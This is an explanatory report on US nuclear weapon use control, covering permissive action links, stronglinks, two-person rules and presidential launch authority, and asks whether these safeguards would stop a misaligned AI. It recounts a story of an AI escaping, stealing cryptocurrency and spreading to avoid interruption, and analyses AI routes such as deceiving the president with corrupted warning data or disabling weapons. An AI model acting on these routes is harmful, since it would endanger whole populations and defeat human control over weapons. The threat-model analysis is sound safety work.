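# Nuclear weapon use control and whether it would stop a misaligned AI

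## What is nuclear use control, and what would an AI have to do to defeat it?

Nuclear use control is the set of locks, procedures and separations a state uses to try to ensure that its nuclear weapons work when the lawful authority orders their use, and at no other time. In the United States, that authority is the president alone. American engineers and officers built most of the US system during the Cold War to guard against thieves, reckless commanders and allied armies. A newer question is whether the same safeguards would stop an AI system acting against its developers' wishes.

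Insiders call the basic requirement for nuclear weapons the always/never rule. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on the arsenal, defines it this way: a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Deterrence depends on both halves. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a nuclear threat loses credibility unless the enemy believes that punishment will follow if, and only if, it crosses a red line.

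The two halves of use control conflict. A lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew that never received the code, perhaps because an enemy strike destroyed the headquarters that held it. A government can guard against that through predelegation, giving commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. According to *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, the drawback is that leaders approve military action without knowing exactly when or how it will happen. The conflict also affects warhead design. One type of explosive resists fire and shock far better than the ordinary kind, but some warheads don't use it because it is heavier and bulkier.

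The problem is sharpest when weapons are kept ready to launch. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, treats readiness as a trade-off that every nuclear state must make when it designs its command system. Missiles that can launch within minutes of a warning are harder for an enemy to destroy on the ground, but they leave less time to discover that the warning was false. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible" (quoted on the web page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

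Officials accept that the conflict is permanent and try to manage it. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the order that binds the laboratories and factories that make US warheads, requires staff to check whether a control adopted for one purpose harms another, and to document the trade-off. For AI, the "always" requirement matters at least as much as the locks. The president must be able to strike at any hour, so a working path from the president to the weapons stays open at all times, and an intruder would try to use that path.

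The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, defines use control as the "positive measures that allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use". Those measures combine design features, operating procedures, security and safety rules. The wording has hardly changed since the department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996).

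Two of its verbs, "prevent" and "delay," are weaker than they sound. The 2024 glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, and adds that the word implies no absolute assurance. "Delay" is useful only if somebody uses the time gained. Barriers at a weapons bunker slow intruders until the security force arrives, but delaying an intruder inside a computer system helps only if a person notices the intrusion.

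### From warning to detonation

A nuclear strike can pass through five stages: warning, decision, order, launch and detonation. Each has its own safeguards. The American ones are the best documented because other nuclear states publish far less.

Warning comes from satellites and radars, and the main protection against a false alarm is to seek confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor. The president has sole authority to order nuclear use and needs nobody else's consent, so the decision depends on one person's judgment and on the quality of the information and advice available. The order goes out as an emergency action message, which is short and coded, and crews authenticate it before acting. Crews of land-based missiles and submarines cannot fire without a code from outside, and two-person rules keep any one officer from acting alone. Detonation has the most physical protection.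 Some weapons carry a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks arming, and modern warheads have "stronglinks", electrical gates that open only to one particular pattern of pulses.

The stronglinks show how much of the system depends on evidence of human intention. A modern firing set has two independent stronglinks, each a switch that locks in its safe position if it receives the wrong pattern. The first pattern represents intent, and designers do not allow the weapon to store it, so a person must enter it. The second commonly comes from a device that senses the weapon's motion, so that a missile warhead, for example, stays safe unless it goes through the expected flight. Some weapons can also disable themselves, either on a person's command or automatically when sensors detect tampering. A given weapon may not have all of these features.

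Nuclear use does not have to involve every step in the chain. A president can order a strike without any warning of attack, and a thief who steals a bomb starts near the end. The safeguards an attacker faces depend on where it enters the chain. A code can show a missile crew that an order came through the proper channel, but not that the president had true information when giving it.

### What a misaligned AI is, and where it might stand

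A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment can arise because developers train modern systems on large amounts of data, often rewarding results that score well, instead of writing out the systems' behavior rule by rule. A system trained this way may learn to get the score by means its developers would have forbidden, or its goals may match theirs only in the situations that came up in training. It may still be competent at planning how to achieve those unintended goals.

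Films linked this idea to nuclear weapons long ago. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer tries to launch American missiles because it does not distinguish a game from a war. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story based on the machine learning of 2022, gives a more technical version. A company trains a program overnight to maximize a reward, and the program works out that it would get the largest reward by controlling the computers that set it. It breaks out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power and spreads to about a billion devices so that nobody can interrupt it. Nuclear arsenals appear late in the story, among the other things people had failed to secure.

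In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy, asks whether the "sci-fi cliché" of the rogue machine could happen. RAND's study of extinction scenarios included nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names loss of control over AI as a third danger of US-Chinese competition, beside losing the race and starting a war. It also predicts that such a race would encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions. That would put AI closer to the weapons without the AI having to break in.

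An AI might therefore have either network access or insider-level access. Network access means it has broken into military or supplier computer systems from outside, as a foreign intelligence service might. It would then have to find its way from ordinary networks to nuclear ones. Futter's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2016 paper for the Royal United Services Institute, judged that these were almost certainly air-gapped, meaning not connected to outside networks. Insider-level access means the AI has legitimate permissions inside the nuclear enterprise, where it might sort warning data, write maintenance software or check parts from suppliers. The air gap offers little protection in this case, because people have already brought the AI inside it.

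Official definitions have only recently begun to cover either position. The 2024 glossary still defines "access" as being physically close enough to a nuclear weapon to tamper with it or damage it, which software cannot be. However, the four standards that govern the safety and control of US nuclear weapon systems now require measures to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, to prevent both deliberate and inadvertent arming or launch without proper orders, and to prevent unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means". In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon official, explained that the earlier standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The digital wording is a recent addition, and it covers actions an AI could take, whether a person or an AI takes them. The public standards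 provide no test results showing how well the required measures work.

### Four outcomes that "seizure" blurs

An AI "seizing" nuclear weapons could mean several different things. Futter divides cyberattacks on nuclear systems into enabling attacks, which cause a launch or an explosion, and disabling attacks, which stop the weapons from working. Enabling attacks need to be divided further, because an AI that fakes a warning would face almost entirely different obstacles from one that tries to operate a warhead. This gives four outcomes.

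An unauthorized launch is one that the lawful authority did not order. To cause one, an AI would have to get past the order and launch links, where crews expect a valid message and hold only part of what they need to act on it. Codes sent from outside, a second officer and, for some weapons, separate storage of essential components are all meant to prevent such a launch. Futter judged that a direct attack on weapon software would probably be very difficult, but he did not rule it out.

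Detonating a nuclear weapon is separate from launching it. A missile can fly without its warhead exploding, and a bomb can in principle explode in a storage vault without being launched. To cause a nuclear explosion, an AI would have to satisfy the devices inside the weapon, including one that requires a signal of human intent. Whether a warhead on a wrongly launched missile would explode depends on whether the launch also supplied the signals those devices require. An AI that could reach only the weapon's surroundings, or that had persuaded somebody to steal the weapon, would still have to satisfy them. For an AI that cannot physically handle the weapon, the physical safeguards are strongest against detonation.

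Codes and locks would not stop a launch that the president was deceived into authorizing. Suppose an AI corrupts the data that officers and the president rely on, or gives them a false account of an enemy's intentions, and the president orders a strike. The codes would be genuine, both launch officers would carry out the order, and the permissive action links would open, because these safeguards are designed to let a valid order through. The Department of Defense would not even class a resulting detonation as deliberate unauthorized use, since for detonations that term covers only those the president did not authorize. Only the warning and decision stages could prevent the launch, and they depend largely on sensors, analysts and the president's own doubts.

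Discussions of AI and nuclear war easily overlook the possibility that an AI could disable the arsenal. The Department of Energy calls this "denial of authorized use" and defines it as any unauthorized act that would keep a nuclear weapon from working as intended when its lawful owners want to use it. Most locks don't prevent this, because a lock that fails in the safe position leaves the weapon unusable, which is what the attacker wants. The department therefore runs a separate program to prevent subversion. The program monitors components, software and suppliers throughout a weapon's life.

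An AI could raise the risk of war by disabling a state's nuclear weapons, which would not require defeating any of the safeguards against unauthorized use. Rendall and colleagues point out that secret cyberattacks could lead a state into a confrontation without knowing that an intruder had compromised its forces, so that both sides expected to do well in a war. A state that suspected such tampering might also feel pressure to act before it lost more of its weapons.

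### Safeguards built against people

Most of the measures in the chain guard against a particular kind of human opponent. The 1996 manual describes warhead design features such as PALs as ways to delay "deliberate unauthorized human acts". The measures also guard against unauthorized use by allies. Under the manual, an American unit keeps custody of weapons that NATO partners would deliver until valid orders arrive through both NATO commanders and the American chain of command.

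The military screens for rogue insiders by examining candidates' security records and medical fitness and interviewing them, and it keeps reviewing them once they have the job. Anyone with access to information about how to bypass a weapon's protections is barred from the two-person teams that can reach the weapon. Guards, fences and sensors protect against saboteurs and thieves.

Some of these controls work on an AI without any change. A coded lock blocks anything that lacks the code, and a gap between two pieces of hardware still separates them. The personal checks work poorly, because an AI has no medical history and an interview shows only how it responds to interviews. The 2024 instruction requires formal certification of software before nuclear operations and repeated evaluation afterward, but certifying that a program performs its function is easier than establishing what it would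 do in circumstances the testers did not anticipate.

The best-known numbers about nuclear safety also concern accidental detonation, not deliberate use. For every US weapon, the handbook limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each serious accident, such as a crash or fire, before the weapon has received its enabling signals. Engineers meet the second limit partly by choosing stronglink patterns that lightning and static electricity are very unlikely to produce. The one-in-a-million figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance that a human or AI deliberately searching for the pattern would succeed.

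## How does a permissive action link work, and which weapons have one?

Around 1960, American engineers developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed. The United States had by then placed nuclear weapons with European forces it did not command, and Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, concluded that the first motive for the PAL was to stop an ally, rather than an enemy, from using them.

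### Weapons on allied aircraft

In 1958 Congress loosened the law on nuclear cooperation with allies on the advice of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the senators and representatives who oversaw the weapons program. The law still required the United States to keep custody of its weapons until hostilities began, but practice on European airfields had gradually departed from this rule. Allied pilots sat on alert in aircraft already loaded with American bombs. The United States was also providing Jupiter missiles for bases in Italy and Turkey, where the host country would share control.

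Late in 1960 five members of the committee inspected more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. According to one later account, they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a loaded aircraft, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. At a German airfield they asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

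The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent its findings to President Kennedy in February 1961. In the covering letter, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use. The committee proposed new ways of arming and disarming weapons to make misuse harder. Little changed at first. An American who toured allied bases in April 1962 found that US custodians at some Air Force sites did not control entry to the fenced areas where the weapons stood. They were there to account for the weapons, and they relied on local troops to deal with intruders.

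According to *Permissive Action Link*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, the committee claimed the idea for the lock, but some evidence suggests that Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, thought of it first, in 1957 or 1958. The weapons laboratories had prototypes within a few years, and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, began a crash program to build coded electromechanical locks.

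The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given what the forces there had to be able to do. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) lists the work of 1960 to 1962 under "Prescribed Action Links". Officials later changed "prescribed" to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive, hoping to appease the military. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, applied more direct pressure by halting further shipments of nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

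### Memorandum 160

Kennedy made the formal decision on 6 June 1962 in *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160. The memorandum committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether for American units or for allies.

His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out the reasoning a week earlier, listing four things a lock might achieve, in order of technical difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it by force.

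Wiesner wrote that protecting seized weapons would take further development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock. He expected the existing locks to give "probably decisive protection against individual psychotics" and to deter troops from acting without orders, but he did not claim that they would stop a well-equipped thief.

Wiesner offered Kennedy five options of increasing scope. The narrowest covered the Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for the four aircraft in each allied squadron that were normally on alert. It would have taken until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered the weapons of American forces in Europe and of attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. The planners expected to finish it in August 1964. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened to a preset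 number. Some bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells would get simple combination locks as a stopgap. The Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that troops might carry close to the front, got no lock because it was too small for the available hardware.

The crash program raised a worry about reliability. Wiesner answered that the devices were too simple to make the weapons themselves less dependable. A weapon would still be useless if its number never arrived from headquarters, but he regarded that as a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the numbers. In an emergency, headquarters could give them to the American custodian beside the weapon, restoring the readiness it had before the lock was installed.

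The Jupiters in Turkey did not yet have locks when the Cuban missile crisis began that October. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs instruct the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than allow a launch without the president's permission. Five months later, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the program a top government priority. Officials were more hesitant about locks for the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, which was based at home. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), they postponed a decision until they had a feasibility report.

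Installation took far longer than Wiesner's schedule allowed. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the secretary of defense reportedly learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PAL and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Finishing the installation took about two more years. As late as 1981, roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

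The armed forces did come to see an advantage in the locks. The locks let them scatter weapons widely in a crisis, which made the weapons harder to destroy or capture, without giving up control. Elliott found this ironic, because a control measure had made it easier to put more weapons in more places.

### What the code does

Before a nuclear weapon can explode, it must go through an arming sequence that ends with the firing system ready to set off the explosives. A PAL places a switch in that sequence. Agnew's proposal of January 1961 already had the basic arrangement. A small decoder sat deep in the weapon, reachable only by taking the weapon apart, and a cable ran from it to a connector that the crew could reach. The switch interrupted the arming circuits until the correct signal came through the connector.

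Entering the code therefore does not fire the weapon. It removes one obstacle, after which the crew must still complete the other arming steps, including the signal of human intent that opens a stronglink. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as "supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons, meaning the rules about who may go near them and who may give orders. (The date comes from an archive catalogue and is probably too early, since the text refers to the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.)

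Engineers gave successive designs letters. The public descriptions agree on the broad development, though not on every detail.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | No limit on attempts; two people can each hold half of the combination |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch, mainly for missile warheads; the crew enters the code with a portable device |
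| Category B | Four digits | Crews can operate it from an aircraft cockpit; later versions limit wrong attempts |
| Category C | Six digits | Limits wrong attempts |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Different codes can open different groups of weapons; some codes serve for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

Elliott gives Category B longer codes than the table does, and other accounts treat Category C as a late version of B. Elliott also dates the multi-code designs to the 1980s, although Category D already appears in the State Department's list.

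A lock that accepts several codes lets the president release some weapons while the others stay locked. If all the weapons in a theater shared one code, releasing it for a few of them would let crews unlock the rest too. With separate codes for each group, headquarters can send the code for a whole group in a single message. Crews can rehearse the procedure with training codes, which make the weapon respond as if it had armed while keeping it locked.

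### Locks that disable the weapon

Designers realized early that a determined thief would try to get around a lock instead of opening it. They therefore stopped trying to build an indestructible lock and worked on making the weapon useless if somebody tampered with it. By 1964, laboratory work had shown that this approach was feasible.

Later PALs lie deep inside the weapon. Elliott describes a tamper-resistant skin and says the PAL may disable or destroy the weapon if an intruder pierces the skin. The Department of Defense, however, describes such automatic protection as a system separate from the PAL.

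Command disable, by contrast, needs a person to start it. It lets authorized staff disable essential components without an explosion, for instance if they are about to lose a weapon to an advancing enemy. Elliott also reports that Category D and F PALs can disable a warhead violently, possibly by remote command, but the government has not published how.

By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not produce a nuclear explosion without the code. This claim applied only to weapons with the later designs. In its 1996 manual, the Department of Defense claimed only that the link would delay unauthorized use. No public test has shown which claim is closer to the truth.

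These protections also make it harder to ensure that a weapon will always work when its use is authorized. A weapon that has locked itself after too many wrong entries may have to go back to the factory before anyone can use it.

### What is documented and what Bellovin inferred

The government classifies the inner workings of PALs, so much of what people say about them is educated guesswork. The best-known guesses come from Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who became interested in PALs through the history of cryptography. In his conference talk *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2006), he offered to "speculate" on how the locks work.

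One hypothesis he examined is that the code acts as a decryption key. The weapon would store some of the information it needs, such as the timing of its firing sequence, in encrypted form. An intruder who cut out the lock would still be unable to read that information without the code. This would be a better safeguard than a switch, which a skilled enough person might in principle bypass.

Bellovin did not claim that American weapons work this way, and he thought the open literature allowed no definite conclusion. He thought the older categories were probably electromechanical switches and suspected that Category F was at least partly electronic, but he found no evidence that any PAL encrypts firing data. Agnew's 1961 proposal, which Bellovin obtained later, describes a switch that interrupts the arming circuits, which is earlier in the sequence than he had guessed. He had also supposed that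 the narrowest option presented to Kennedy concerned weapons in Germany or France, but Wiesner's memorandum names the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy.

There is better evidence that PALs use some cryptography. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters, wrote in 1987 that designers had built cryptographic techniques into the coded switch and the equipment that controls it. Elliott notes that recent weapons contain small computers, which would make such calculations possible. By 1998 engineers had also built, but not put into service, a prototype PAL using public-key cryptography, in which one key scrambles a message and a different one unscrambles it. None of this shows that the warhead itself needs decrypted data to explode.

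### Safety devices answer a different problem

Discussions of nuclear security often conflate PALs with stronglinks, weaklinks and environmental sensors. All of these can keep a weapon from exploding, but most of them guard against accidents, which do not adapt to obstacles.

Their history starts with a different kind of failure, an accident in January 1961 in which a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. Donnell (2011), in the Sandia paper *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that such an accident can reproduce the conditions of a real attack, because a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one the crew has dropped. Sensors that detect a fall cannot tell the two apart, so engineers added the signal of human intent.

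A weaklink is a part the weapon needs to explode, built to fail early under heat or damage from a fire or impact. In a fire, the weaklink should fail before the barrier around the firing system gives way, after which the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Donnell describes this as assured safety, meaning that the design should hold in any accident, including one nobody predicted. Engineers rely on physical properties such as melting points because they cannot test a weapon in every combination of fire, crushing and stray current.

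A human opponent's behavior can't be predicted from a physical property such as a melting point, because a person can study a device and choose the conditions it faces. The intent signal does not need to be secret to work, and Sandia has usually treated it as unclassified, whereas a PAL depends entirely on the secrecy of its code.

Environmental sensors help prevent both accidents and unauthorized use, to a limited degree. They block arming until they detect the motions of a real delivery, which would hinder a thief who had a warhead but no missile. They give no protection if someone launches the missile carrying the warhead. Elliott notes that stronglinks also hinder deliberate misuse, though he regards them primarily as safety devices.

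### Why a faster guesser does no better

Limiting the number of tries makes a code harder to guess. Suppose a lock has a random six-digit code and shuts permanently after ten wrong entries. Ten different guesses cover 10 of the 1,000,000 possible codes, so the chance of success is 1 in 100,000.

Guessing faster does not improve the odds. A clerk who enters ten codes in a minute and a machine that enters them in a thousandth of a second have the same chance of success, because the lock allows each only ten tries. Great computing power helps an attacker who can test millions of codes on its own equipment, but here the attacker can test guesses only on the lock itself.

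Changing the details of the example changes the odds, but guessing faster still wouldn't help. With a twelve-digit code, ten tries would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of success. If any of six codes opened the six-digit lock, which would be more convenient, the chance would rise to about 1 in 17,000. Somebody who could make ten tries on each of a hundred weapons, each with a single six-digit code, would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlocking one, and would have to reach all hundred.

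Speed does matter when a lock allows unlimited tries. According to Elliott, the first electromechanical PALs did, and a four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. A thief who had taken the weapon away could try them all, though a disloyal officer among colleagues would not get the chance. This is one reason the term "PAL" covers devices of very different strength.

The example also assumes that people choose a random code and keep it secret. A former launch officer has claimed that the Strategic Air Command set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeroes. The Air Force disputes this, but if he is right, the code made a sound lock useless. An attacker who can't guess a code, whether a spy or an AI, will look for the people and systems that hold it.

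Deciding who holds the codes raises the always/never conflict again. Codes held at a single headquarters can be lost with it, but distributing them further down the chain of command gives an intruder more people and storage places to target. Elliott concludes that no technology removes this conflict. The military seems to spread PAL codes fairly widely, though not down to the officers in charge of individual weapons, and some air bases have held them in what appears to be encrypted form. The codes that accompany the president identify him to the officers who would send the order, but they do not unlock any weapon.

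### Which weapons have a PAL

American nuclear bombs have PALs. Elliott's 2005 inventory lists Category D or F PALs on every version of the B61 and B83 bombs, including the B61s meant for fighter-bombers, the kind the United States stations with NATO allies. It also lists Category D PALs on the W80 cruise missile warhead. The United States has since retired some of these types and rebuilt others, so the list shows the general pattern, not the current stockpile.

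Elliott gives the PAL type as "unknown" for all five ballistic missile warheads on his list, but he does not say that they have none. The publicly documented protection for these weapons is in the launch system. In 1996 the Department of Defense described a Positive Enable System, which requires particular codes to launch a land-based missile, and a separate Code Enable System for the arming circuits of bombs and of cruise missiles on bombers and submarines. The official definition of a PAL covers devices that block launching as well as arming, and some writers call the Minuteman launch lock a PAL. But a launch lock does not necessarily protect a warhead that someone has removed from the missile.

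The Navy long resisted coded locks on its submarine missiles because a submarine at sea is hard to capture, no foreign forces share custody, and messages arrive slowly enough that a crew waiting for a code might never receive one. Elliott believed in 2005 that an American submarine crew could in theory conspire to launch without a code from outside. The Department of Defense's more recent public account contradicts this for current boats. British Trident submarines, by contrast, have no PAL, and Britain relies on their crews and procedures.

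The United States offered other nuclear states help with the locks, because an accident or theft abroad would endanger Americans too. It approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but Soviet officials weren't interested. According to one American insider, they relied on people watching other people. A former Soviet general has implied that the Soviets adopted some kind of technical controls at some point.

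### After the code is released

Once headquarters sends the correct code, a PAL no longer prevents the weapon's use, even if a false warning prompted the order. It also cannot check whether the sender was authorized, so an order to use nuclear weapons carries its own authentication, separate from the unlock code.

The B-1 bomber, which no longer has a nuclear role, had no equipment for entering PAL codes from the cockpit, so ground staff had to unlock its bombs before takeoff. Because the bombs were already unlocked in flight, a second coded switch kept the crew from releasing them until another code arrived.

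Wiesner wanted locks to restrain American and allied troops under high tension or in battle. Under those same conditions, a government would be most tempted to send out the codes early, for fear of losing contact with its forces. Some designs let crews relock a weapon or change its code once the danger passes, but this works only if the crew still has the weapon and is willing to relock it.

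## How many people does it take to order and carry out a launch?

The president can order an American nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, but the military requires at least two people for every step of carrying it out. This applies to handling the codes, preparing the order and operating the weapons, so that each person can stop the other. Permissive action links depend on this arrangement, because a code protects a weapon only while the people who hold the code follow the rules.

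### From the president to the crews

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former White House official, distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The United States designed its procedure mainly for the first case, an incoming attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces that procedure down to the crews.

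Once satellites detect a launch, officers at the warning centers judge how likely the attack is to be real and bring in increasingly senior people. If the threat looks serious, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon connects the president to an emergency conference. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would normally join. Any of them might be out of reach, and the president can ignore those who answer. When the talk turns to strike options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon opens a more formal "decision conference".

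A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a short list of prepared strikes. The president can ask for a strike that isn't on the list. Planners can draw up a small one fairly quickly, with a hurried legal review, but a large one would take too long in a crisis.

To give the order, the president proves his identity by reading a code from a plastic card nicknamed the biscuit. The code doesn't show whether he is well or sober. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital trash can after he was shot in 1981.

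The Pentagon center then turns the decision into an emergency action message of reportedly about 150 characters. The message gives the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take one minute. If an attack has destroyed the center, an airborne command post can take over. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, cites some estimates that 250 ground, air and space systems support the president's authority.

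Crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Land-based missiles can launch within about two minutes of the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. No one can recall or disarm them in flight. A missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to arrive, and experts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

If the president woke the military instead, there would be no such deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask why the president wanted a strike and bring other officials into the discussion. They would also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. Kehler thought it implausible that they would simply comply.

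This check may fail because officers presume that orders from the proper authority are lawful, and the penalty for disobeying a lawful order in wartime can be death. Only the command center and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to question the order. A crew underground learns that the order is authentic, but not why the president gave it. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked in 1973, while training to be a missile officer, how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

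Senior officials have twice tried to add a check on the president's launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to consult him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if an order came. Neither man had the power to block a launch order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) states that advisers may counsel the president but are "then required to transmit and implement the orders".

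### Why the decision belongs to one person

Presidents first claimed sole authority as a way to restrain the military. The July 1945 directive to bomb Japan cited the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. According to the general who ran the bomb project, President Truman's part was deciding not to interfere. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, the chief of staff wrote that nobody was to use a third bomb "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

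Truman kept that control after the war. In 1948, when the defense secretary wanted the armed forces to have custody of the bombs, Truman answered that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The weapons had no locks then, so whoever held one could use it. That September the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

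The usual argument for sole authority today is speed. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in half an hour, planners wanted the president to be able to respond before an attack destroyed American missiles or the command system. A single decision-maker also avoids deadlock, and the president, unlike the generals, answers to voters. Truman used sole authority to slow the military down, but it now allows a president to act before anyone can object.

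In the 1950s, however, a single decision-maker seemed too slow and too easy to kill, so President Eisenhower authorized some uses of nuclear weapons in advance, a practice called predelegation. In April 1956 he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders order nuclear strikes after a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try.

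In January 1961, adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a thermonuclear war. According to Blair's *MAD Fiction* (2014), Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked Eisenhower's letters. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy.

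Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one had attacked. President Johnson narrowed the orders that October after the aides he met with unanimously advised it. Later presidents withdrew more of the authority commanders had been given in advance to use nuclear weapons. The last formal grant, to the commander of North American air defense, seems to have ended in 1992.

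Commanders broke no rule by holding this authority, because presidents themselves had suspended the rule that only the president decides. The presidents wanted to be sure the weapons could still be used after an attack on Washington. Better warning systems and communications later made it easier to take the authority back.

### Bruce Blair's case for checks

Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and then spent decades studying nuclear command. In a *Q&A* interview with Jacobson (2018), he said the job had taught him how fast a launch unfolds and that there was "really no latitude to question an order". He accepted that the president alone should decide how to answer a confirmed nuclear attack, but he worried mainly that a president might start a nuclear war without cause.

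Blair also worried that a president who believed an attack was under way would have roughly six minutes to decide whether to launch, and that the pressure might lead the president to act on incomplete information. His 2014 essay quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said planners had built a system that steered presidents toward launching before the first warhead landed.

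Blair described a proposal to pass a president's order for first use through the attorney general and the defense secretary as well. The attorney general would have to certify that the strike was proportionate and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would remove the threat. Two more people would then have to be persuaded and give their reasons. Blair said that relying on officers to disobey was "not reassuring".

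This proposal would help less with the six-minute decision. Knight-Boyle points out that a second official might be dead or unreachable during an attack, and might owe his job to the president he is meant to restrain. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander in chief would also raise constitutional problems. She concludes that sole authority may be the least bad arrangement while nuclear weapons exist, which she regards as an argument against the weapons.

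Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, said he worried little about a president who ordered a strike out of nowhere. He thought there was much less protection against a president who behaved erratically in a war, when a legal justification would be easier to find.

In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher judges that limits on retaliation are unlikely but limits on first use are possible. She notes that current policy already lets a president wait out an attack and strike back with the surviving forces. Waiting would leave time to find out whether a warning of attack was true, but would mean accepting nuclear explosions on American territory if it was.

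Two bills in Congress would limit first use of nuclear weapons by withholding money for it. One, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require a declaration of war that expressly authorizes the strike. According to Congress.wiki's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, the bill counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Read literally, this definition might also cover a launch ordered on warning alone, before any weapon had exploded.

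Representative Scott Peters's bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would leave the decision to launch a first strike with the president. With some exceptions, it would also require the secretary of defense to submit a certification to congressional leaders no more than seven days before the strike. Peters describes it as a certification that the order is valid and legal.

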